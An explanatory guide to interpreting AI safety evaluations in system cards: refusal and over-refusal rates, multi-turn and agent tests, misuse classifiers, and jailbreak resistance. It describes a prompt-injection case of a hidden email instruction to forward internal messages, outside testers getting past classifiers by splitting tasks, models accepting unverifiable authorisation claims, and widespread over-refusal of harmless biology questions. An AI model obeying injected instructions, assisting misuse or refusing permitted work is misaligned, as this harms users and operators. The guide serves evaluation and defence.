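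Anthropic's harmful set measures how a model handles requests that clearly break the rules, across a broad range of subjects, while OpenAI's measures whether a model has improved on the kind of conversation that its predecessors handled poorly. Because the tests measure different things, a score of 95% for one company's model and 90% for the other's don't show which is safer.

### Astra's biology results

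A single average for harmful requests would be especially unhelpful in biology, because a question about growing bacteria could be for a school project or a weapons programme. OpenAI splits Astra's biology refusal results into three groups.

| Type of biology request | Astra's score | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 0.998 | 2 |
| Dual-use | 0.970 | 30 |
| Benign, share not over-refused | 0.978 | 22 |

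These scores are proportions, so 0.998 is the same as 99.8%. Higher is better in every row, but a failure in the first row (severe harm) means the model was too permissive, while a failure in the last row (benign requests) means it refused someone it should have helped.

The order of the scores makes sense. Requests for severe harm are usually the easiest to recognise and the most dangerous, so a developer should want the fewest failures there. Dual-use requests are harder to judge because the right answer may be to help with only part of the request. Two failures in 1,000 could still matter more than thirty if the two would help someone make a weapon and the thirty would reveal slightly too much about a laboratory technique.

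The benign score means that Astra needlessly refused about one harmless biology request in 45. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on the API was 0%, but that test used different prompts covering 16 policy areas, so the difference between the two rates is weak evidence of which model a biologist would find more helpful.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the better point of comparison, and the three rows need to be read together. A developer can usually raise the scores for severe and dual-use requests by making the model more cautious, but this is likely to lower the benign score. When a new model gains in the first two rows and loses in the last, its developer has made a trade-off, and may have had good reason to. The model's judgement has improved only if it becomes safer without refusing more biologists. OpenAI's general chart shows improvement on both measures, but it combines many subjects, so it does not guarantee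 the same improvement in biology.

The average of the three scores is 0.982, but it is almost meaningless because it could rise if the model gave fewer dangerous answers or if it refused fewer students.

### Weak spots behind a good average

Fable 5.1's overall harmless response rate was 94.67%, but the model did much better on some subjects and worse on others. On child safety, which Anthropic reports separately, the rate was 99.90% on the API and 99.98% on claude.ai. Through the API, the model failed on about one child-safety request in 1,000, compared with roughly 53 in 1,000 across all subjects.

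An average allows for much larger differences than that. If 15 of the 16 areas had matched the child-safety score and all areas had equal weight, the last area could have scored 16% and the overall rate would still have been 94.67%. This did not happen, since Anthropic found weaknesses in at least three areas, but readers could not have ruled it out from the overall rate alone.

An average across languages can also hide a weak result. If a model scores 99% in six languages and 80% in a seventh, its average is 96.3%, almost exactly what Opus 5 scored on the API. One harmful request in five would succeed in the weak language, and anyone could use a translation tool to write requests in it. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but it reports only a combined harmless response rate for all seven.

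A failure limited to one subject in one language is even easier to miss. Sixteen subjects in seven languages make 112 combinations. With equal weights, a model that failed every request about targeted violence in Hindi but did perfectly on everything else would still score 99.1%.

Over-refusal can be just as uneven. Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai is 0.34% overall and 0.17% for child safety, so the rate in at least one other area must be above 0.34%. The model could also have the same overall rate if it refused more than 5% of harmless requests in one area and none in the rest, and a charity or clinic working in that area would notice.

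Separate scores for each category show weak spots that an average would hide. OpenAI reports results by category for a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly worse on hate. OpenAI says the drop was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but readers know to check the hate score in the next card.

A developer that publishes only an average may still name the weak areas in the text around the table, as Anthropic does for illegal substances. A customer whose users write in Korean about medicines can also ask the developer for that score, or write a few hundred realistic requests in Korean, half of them harmless, and count how many harmful ones the model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses.

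## Reading the tests of long conversations, vulnerable users and agents

A single-turn test ends after one response, but harm often develops over a longer exchange. Someone who begins by asking about sleep may twenty messages later mention that they have stopped eating. Someone who wants access to children may start by posing as a teacher. Developers therefore run multi-turn tests, in which graders judge the whole conversation. They also test agents, and for these graders must judge the model's actions as well as its text.

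### How a multi-turn test works

Anthropic's policy experts write a specification for a fictional user, covering who the person is, what they want and which tactics they will use to get it. For the Fable 5.1 card, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the user's messages from that specification, and Fable 5.1 answered them. A grader then checked the conversation against a rubric of criteria specific to the type of harm being tested. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

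Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas because each area has its own rubric. A model might fail one rubric for a badly worded sentence of sympathy, and another only for giving usable instructions. The fictional users may also be more persistent in one area than in another. If a model scores 60% on self-harm and 90% on elections, that doesn't show that it handles elections better. The useful comparisons are between models, or between configurations of one model, in the same area of the same card.

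The test for an area can also change from card to card. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations with one that has 16 scenarios, each with 10 conversations. The fictional user reveals the deception gradually, and some requests look like routine work, such as debugging code or sorting posts. Partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as a failure, so the old and new scores are not comparable.

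A model playing a user from written instructions is also an imperfect substitute for a frightened or devious person. The scores indicate which configuration is safer more reliably than they indicate how often real conversations go wrong.

### Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai prompt

The table shows Anthropic's results in three areas. Higher is better, and the figures in brackets are margins of error in percentage points.

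| | Single harmful requests, API | Long conversations, API | Long conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

In self-harm tests, Fable 5.1 almost never failed on single risky requests. In long conversations, it failed two out of five times without a system prompt and about one in seventeen times with the claude.ai prompt.

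The wide margins suggest a small test. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points around 60% implies about 50 conversations, so Fable 5.1 passed roughly 30 of them without the prompt and 47 with it. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could easily explain the gap between Fable 5.1's 60% and the 69% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the API. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, scored 58% and 54%, which gives some idea of how much the result can vary when the model stays the same.

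The same caution applies to the claude.ai column. Fable 5 scored 100% on self-harm and Fable 5.1 scored 94%, a drop that may amount to three conversations.

On child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 84% on the API, which is within the margin of error of the other recent models' 86% to 89%. Its perfect score on claude.ai is reported without a margin, but it does not prove a failure rate of zero. The margin on the API score implies roughly 150 conversations, and a model that failed 2% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

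The claude.ai system prompt made no measurable difference on elections. On the API, without that prompt, Fable 5.1 failed only one of 300 harmful single-turn requests, so that test left almost no room for improvement. But about one in ten long conversations failed with or without the prompt. A system prompt that works well for one kind of harm may do little for another.

### What the reviewers found in the transcripts

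Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations, and their written findings help explain the scores. They found that the model sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent, and sometimes loosened limits it had already set. It was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as a violent extremist when the user framed the request as academic or historical. The reviewers did not find these patterns everywhere, and the model usually still declined the most dangerous steps. In one influence-operations test, it helped write a social-media campaign but would not produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

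Two election cases show how small the difference between a good and a poor answer can be. A user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. Another user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could make one.

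In some child-safety conversations, the model accepted an academic or protective reason for the questions and gave specific details about grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that this would not meaningfully help an abuser, because literature on protecting children is just as detailed. That is a fair point about the information, but a model, unlike a published guide, can also adapt it to one person's circumstances.

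The self-harm findings were mixed. The model was less likely than Mythos 5 to suggest substitutes such as holding ice cubes, which clinicians dispute, and more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. But it tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief, and it sometimes reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. These statements always appeared in responses that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards other people. Some of the failed conversations may therefore have contained mostly good advice, but Anthropic does not give a breakdown.

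For disordered eating, Anthropic reports scores only for single requests (95.69% on the API and 99.43% on claude.ai), so the written findings are the only multi-turn evidence. When users described bingeing or purging, the model was less likely than Mythos 5 to volunteer personal calorie figures. When users described restricting food, it still tended to calculate such figures, mostly to persuade them to eat more. It also more readily commented on a user's health from photographs of their body. The findings don't include rates, so a clinic cannot estimate how often to expect these responses.

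### Building a service on the API

A company that uses the API has to supply its own version of the instructions that raised the claude.ai scores, and it can use Anthropic's findings to decide what to cover. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the claude.ai prompt to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. The prompt already included instructions not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, and to refer users to a helpline that is still running.

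Anthropic says the claude.ai prompt is public, so a company can adapt its wording. The company should then test its finished service with long conversations, because the rest of its prompt may conflict with the safety instructions. For example, a companion app that tells the model to stay in character and agree with the user could undo much of the safety instructions' effect. Claude.ai is for adults only, and companies whose services are for minors have to follow additional rules under Anthropic's usage policy.

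These customers should expect to repeat the work with each new model. In the earlier card for Fable 5, Anthropic also reported that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It relied largely on changes to the claude.ai prompt to address this, and API customers did not get those changes automatically.

### OpenAI's simulated users

OpenAI tests for two related problems that have no separate scores in Anthropic's card. Its mental health tests cover conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, according to its GPT-5.1 card. Its emotional reliance tests look for responses that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced both sets in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

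For Astra, OpenAI tested both areas and self-harm with realistic but adversarial simulated users. The conversation changes with the model's answers, so a model that answers poorly early on may face a harder conversation than one that answers well. Like the Production Benchmarks, these tests use deliberately difficult cases. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

OpenAI scores each message the model writes and reports the share that follow its policies, while Anthropic scores each conversation. Suppose a developer runs 100 conversations with 10 model messages in each, and graders find 40 bad messages among the 1,000. If one bad message is enough to fail a conversation, the scores are as follows.

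| Where the 40 bad messages occur | Score by message | Score by conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 40 conversations | 96% | 60% |
| Two in each of 20 conversations | 96% | 80% |
| Ten in each of 4 conversations | 96% | 96% |

The same model could therefore score 96% under one method and 60% under the other. A reader cannot convert one score to the other without knowing how the failures cluster.

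A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to produce a bad message. If each message has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, about 90% of ten-message conversations will contain no bad messages, compared with about 61% of fifty-message conversations. Scoring by message is less sensitive to how long the developer lets each test run, but scoring by conversation better reflects the risk to someone in distress, who may act on one bad answer after nine good ones.

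### Warning signs and younger users

Some of OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence use conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The model has to notice the pattern and try to calm the situation. A real user can also open a new conversation, which a test confined to one conversation doesn't cover. Running the same tests with safety context addresses this weakness, and Astra improved on every set. Safety context could also carry a false alarm from one conversation into the next, so a full assessment would include novelists, worried relatives and other users who mean no harm.

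OpenAI's tests for users under 18 measure whether Astra follows stricter rules when the user is a teenager, whereas Anthropic's child-safety tests are mainly about adults who might harm children. OpenAI's stricter rules include refusing romantic roleplay and not encouraging dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

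The protections for teenagers were on during those tests, but in the live product they depend on OpenAI knowing or correctly predicting that the user is under 18. A parent would need to know how often the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, which these tests don't measure.

### Requests to agents

An agent can do harm even when its final message is unobjectionable. Suppose someone tells an agent to send threatening emails to a former colleague. The agent might send them and then say that it cannot help with harassment. A grader who read only the final message would pass it. OpenAI therefore judges the agent's actions as well as its final response, and found Astra better than its predecessor at recognising harmful tasks and avoiding harmful actions.

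Anthropic tests misuse of Claude Code with 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones. The malicious requests include writing malware and building software to monitor someone without consent. The permitted ones include testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic runs each request ten times, for a total of 610 runs of each kind.

| | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests assisted | Malicious runs not refused | Permitted runs not assisted |
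|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | About 59 | About 10 |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | About 100 | About 2 |

Mythos 5.1 let through about 41 fewer malicious runs than Opus 5 but failed to help in about 8 more permitted ones. Most companies would probably accept that trade, although a security firm that sends only permitted requests would get more help from Opus 5.

Because the test runs each request ten times, Mythos 5.1's 59 failures could come from about six requests that it almost always accepts, or from many requests that it accepts once in ten tries. The overall percentage is the same in both cases, but in the second, a user could often succeed by asking again.

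The models rank differently when the agent operates a computer through its screen or command line. Anthropic's test used 112 harmful tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, or 96 of the 112. Developers of browser assistants would therefore draw a different conclusion than developers of coding tools. The test included no permitted tasks, so part of Opus 5's advantage could come from refusing too much.

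The alignment chapter, which covers whether a model acts as its developer intends, also has findings on misuse. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. That matters for coding agents, because a hired tester and an intruder would both write "I have permission to test this server". Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse in the audit than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. However, those models may also be less capable of giving dangerous help.

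In the influence-campaign test, the helpful-only model scored in the range associated with Anthropic's upper threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The score was near the top of what the test could measure, and the model's targets were simulated people, so success with them is weak evidence that it could win the trust of real voters.

### Prompt injection

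In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, rather than the person trying to cause harm as in a misuse test. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The agent should ignore the hidden instruction and write the summary, not refuse the request. A model can therefore be good at refusing harmful users and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

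OpenAI also uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the instructions of the business running the service. The results below concern indirect prompt injection, in which the injected instructions come from a third party.

Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that people submitted in its public competitions. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Astra would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance, Astra's rate would be about 0.6% per attempt. Even at that rate, an attacker who sent the same email to a thousand inboxes could expect about six agents to follow its hidden instruction.

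The result depends heavily on the attacker and the task. The next table gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, including any answers from fallback models. The last column gives the results with added filters that scan incoming material for hidden instructions and, for browsers, a check that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the added protection | With it |
|---|---|---|
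| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, a stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% |

All rows except the first show rates per attempt. The 1.0% and the 56.87% are both for Fable 5.1, but the benchmark used a fixed collection of attacks, while Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Real attackers rarely get that much practice on their target. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive but still useful as a stress test.

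All the successful attacks behind the 56.87%, like those behind the 9.26%, were on the fallback model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This offers customers little reassurance, because the cyber classifier determines which model answers, and it sent about 64% of the requests to the weaker fallback model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

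## Judging the misuse classifiers around the model

Developers usually run the refusal tests in a system card with the misuse classifiers off, so a reader has to judge the classifiers separately. To do that, the reader needs to know what share of harmful exchanges the classifiers catch and what share of harmless ones they block. Developers rarely publish both figures for the same system.

### A cheap check on all traffic, then a careful one

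Running a large, accurate classifier on every conversation is expensive, and a small one makes more mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both screen all traffic with a fast first check and pass anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one, which decides whether to block.

The first check can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers the second check. Misses are more serious, since in the simplest version of this design the second check runs only on exchanges the first one flags. If the first check flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Even a perfect second check could not raise that above 98%.

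Anthropic's version grew out of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's researchers used it to generate large amounts of synthetic training data, so they could respond to a new threat by editing the rules and retraining. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the model's output as the model produced it.

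*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. The team, also at Anthropic, first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. An answer about food flavourings can look harmless unless the classifier also reads the message in which the user made "flavouring" a code word for a chemical. The exchange classifier was more accurate but needed more computing, so the team added a smaller classifier to check traffic first and pass only about 10% of it to the larger one.

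Their final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model already computes. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to keep a single odd word from triggering it.

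When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, evaluates the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. In the team's tests, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production queries refused |
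|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

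Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that more than sevenfold drop must have come from something other than the new architecture, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the two before it, and its clearest advantage over them is that it takes less compute to run.

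### How Fable 5.1 and Astra use the design

Anthropic modelled Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards on this work. A probe sends any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to a trained language model, and the two outputs together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse.

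In the first tier of OpenAI's checks on Astra, fast classifiers detect whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A flag from any one of them sends the conversation to the second tier, a "safety reasoner", which is a language model that OpenAI trained to match responses against a list of threats and block the high-risk ones. OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the help it restricts for ordinary users.

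In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's activations while it generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses delivery to the user while a separate check is run on the text, then either resumes delivery or blocks the text. A false alarm from the activation classifiers therefore only makes the user wait.

A topical classifier should flag a harmless question about cell biology, because the question is about biology. The first tier's flag rate is therefore a poor measure of needless blocking. The second tier's block rate is the one that matters to users.

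OpenAI also runs a misalignment monitor, which checks whether agents exceed their users' instructions. A good result for this monitor is not evidence about misuse, which is a different risk.

### Recall, false positives and precision

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. With a lower threshold, the system catches more harmful exchanges and also stops more harmless ones. Better training can help the system catch more harmful exchanges while stopping fewer harmless ones.

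In a hypothetical example, people hold a million conversations with a model, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,099 | 994,901 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures describe this result, and each divides by a different total or counts different cases.

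| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases | 99 ÷ 100 = 99% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases | 5,000 ÷ 999,900 = 0.5% |
| Precision | Harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged | 99 ÷ 5,099 = 1.9% |
| Flag rate | All cases flagged ÷ all cases | 5,099 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.51% |

Only about 2% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier correctly leaves 99.5% of harmless conversations unflagged. Harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that a 0.5% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than there are harmful conversations. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of its level here.

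Precision also depends on whose traffic the classifier screens. If 1 conversation in 100 were harmful, as might be true of accounts already under suspicion, two-thirds of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

A developer's response to a flag should depend on the classifier's precision. Blocking one answer inconveniences the user, but banning everyone flagged in the example would close thousands of innocent accounts to remove at most 99 guilty ones. OpenAI may send accounts that reach certain risk thresholds for deeper automated review, and in some cases a person reviews them. This extra review is sensible when most individual flags are probably wrong.

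The same arithmetic helps interpret the 0.05% flag rate in the 2026 trial, which amounts to 500 flags per million queries. If 1 query in 10,000 was harmful, at most 100 of those flags could have been correct, so at least 80% were false alarms. Developers can only estimate the true share of harmful queries because they don't see the cases their systems miss.

Cunningham and colleagues measure misses by attack success instead of recall. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract help with weapons, their best probe failed to stop a harmful answer about 1.4% of the time. This doesn't mean recall was 98.6%, because some of those attacks would have failed without any classifier, for instance when the model refused.

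The team also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, even though the probe and classifiers were all set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats.

### What the Fable 5.1 card reports

Anthropic tests the recall of Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers on examples from every category it means to block, and the classifiers "fully saturate" the test. A score at the ceiling can't hide a weak category the way an average of 95% could.

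A perfect score on a limited test does not rule out rare misses. The result also covers only harm that is recognisable within a single example, and outside testers got past the same safeguards by splitting a task into innocent pieces.

Anthropic compares how often each model's safeguards block two kinds of harmless defensive request. For requests to search source code for security flaws, Fable 5.1's safeguards block less often than Fable 5's and about as often as Opus 5's. For general defensive coding, such as repairing known flaws or responding to a break-in, they block significantly less often than Fable 5's but more often than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. A security team doing mostly general defensive coding can expect fewer interruptions with Opus 5 than with Fable 5.1.

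The card also shows why block rates need a recall figure beside them. Sonnet 5 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but it does not catch all of the prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs.

In both tests, a language model grades samples of real traffic. Anthropic drew the samples for the flaw-finding test from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. If those probes resemble the first stage of the production system, the samples will contain too few of the cases that the first stage misses, and the classifiers will look better than they are.

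Readers should also check what the developer means by a false positive. The Fable 5.1 card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that Anthropic will keep blocking some benign uses out of caution, so a harmless request that Anthropic deliberately blocks is not a false positive. However, Anthropic's August update on Fable 5's biology safeguards uses the term for very low-risk requests that fall inside its safety margin, which is closer to what a user would call a false alarm.

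### What OpenAI reports

For GPT-5.6, the family before Astra, OpenAI published the recall of a monitor with the same two tiers.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generation (the model's response) | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about one biology case in 19 and one cybersecurity case in five. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult by combining borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and artificial examples of rare behaviour, so the monitor probably catches a larger share of blatant requests. Readers can't assume these figures apply to Astra, because OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

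The overall row shows how much it helps to check both the prompt and the response. Suppose both checks cover the same cases and a flag from either one counts. If their misses were unrelated, overall recall would be about 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The actual cybersecurity figure is 80.6%, less than one point above the response check alone. If both checks do work this way, the cybersecurity checks miss mostly the same cases, and the second layer adds much less protection than its own score suggests.

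OpenAI accepts some misses because it thinks a person trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored help. If each harmful request had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the monitor, three in a row would all get past it about once in 7,000 tries. But misses are unlikely to be independent, since someone who finds wording that works can use it again.

The GPT-5.6 table gives only recall, not how often harmless requests are flagged. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The next table gives its results as OpenAI reports them, which provide a more complete picture.

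| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests, allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, while needless refusals rose from about 10 to 47 per 1,000 harmless requests. SecureBio counted both refusals by the model and blocks by the classifiers, so the test measures the two together. SecureBio chose which requests belonged in each group, so some of Astra's apparent misses may be requests that OpenAI's policy permits.

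### Fable 5 and the biology questions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the classifiers flagged, and the company promised to tell users whenever this happened. It presented this fallback as a far better experience than an outright refusal.

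It deliberately set a very wide boundary for biology. Most requests related to biology or chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8, including questions about symptoms and lab results. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggered the switch, though he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that independent testers ran into the same problem. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

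Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused and then counting every refusal as a failure. The score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, because Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

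Fallback therefore reduced performance very little on those questions, because the older model could answer them too. The loss is probably larger on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

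Fallback also worked differently on the API, where a flagged request to Fable 5 came back as a refusal unless the customer had enabled a retry on Opus 4.8. A company that didn't know this could have launched a health app that returned no answer to many ordinary questions. In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered.

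On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

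### Anthropic's case for a wide margin

Misuse is hard to classify mainly because harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can describe the work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore blocks harmful and dual-use requests, along with some that are very likely harmless, so that a disguised request has to look more innocent to get through.

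The company said it widened the band with Fable 5 because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models used biological reasoning alone to predict how changes to a virus's outer shell would affect its assembly, and did better than specialised protein models. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

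Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology. Accepting many false alarms for a short time was reasonable, because a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, while after a false alarm a slightly weaker model usually answers instead.

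That argument justifies a margin but not any particular width. Two months after launch, Anthropic removed 85% of the biology fallbacks and said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. If recall held steady, most of the fallbacks at launch had added little protection against those requests, but if it fell, some of the improvement for users came from reduced safety. Anthropic published no recall figure for either version, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

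### Why 5%, 8% and nearly 100% can all be right

The same classifiers can produce very different fallback and refusal rates when the mix of requests differs, as it did in three measurements of Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, Artificial Analysis reported them in about 8% of tasks, and Vals AI found refusals on almost all biology and cybersecurity questions.

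Suppose the classifiers flag every biology or cybersecurity request and 1% of other requests, and that each session or task contains a single request. The shares in the middle column are invented.

| Who sends the requests | Share on biology or cybersecurity | Resulting fallback rate |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 3% | 4% |
| A tester with many science questions | 7% | 8% |
| A biologist at work | 100% | 100% |

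The classifiers behave the same way in every row. A session rate for all users is useful to Anthropic, which has to plan for all of them, but a biologist can learn almost nothing from it.

The chance of a fallback also grows with the number of requests in a session. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering one, about 5% of ten-request sessions and 39% of hundred-request agent tasks will include at least one fallback. This may help explain why Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where the safeguards could interrupt a long job.

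For the same reason, Fable 5's rate of under 5% of sessions can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in the 2026 classifier trial. A session can hold many queries, and Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, while the paper's classifiers targeted weapons.

The 85% reduction is also an average. Fallbacks may have gone from constant to almost none for a patient asking about blood tests, with no noticeable change for a virologist. A laboratory that tests Fable on its own requests should turn off the API's retry option so that every flag shows up as a refusal. It should also repeat the test after each classifier update, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without releasing a new model.

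## Judging the tests against deliberate attack

People who intend harm often keep trying after a refusal, and a model that responds safely to plain requests may still fail against a jailbreak. In OpenAI's refusal test, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of biology requests in the "severe" group. In the corresponding jailbreak test, where attackers disguised their requests, it resisted only 10.3% of attempts.

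Developers test for this weakness by replaying a fixed set of known attacks, running automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and hiring human red teams. Good results on each kind of test support different conclusions, and none proves that the next attacker will fail.

### Fixed sets of known attacks

In a fixed-set test, the developer sends every model the same saved attack prompts and counts how many each one resists. OpenAI's set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts were written by attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so the results describe the models alone.

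| Attacks resisted | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

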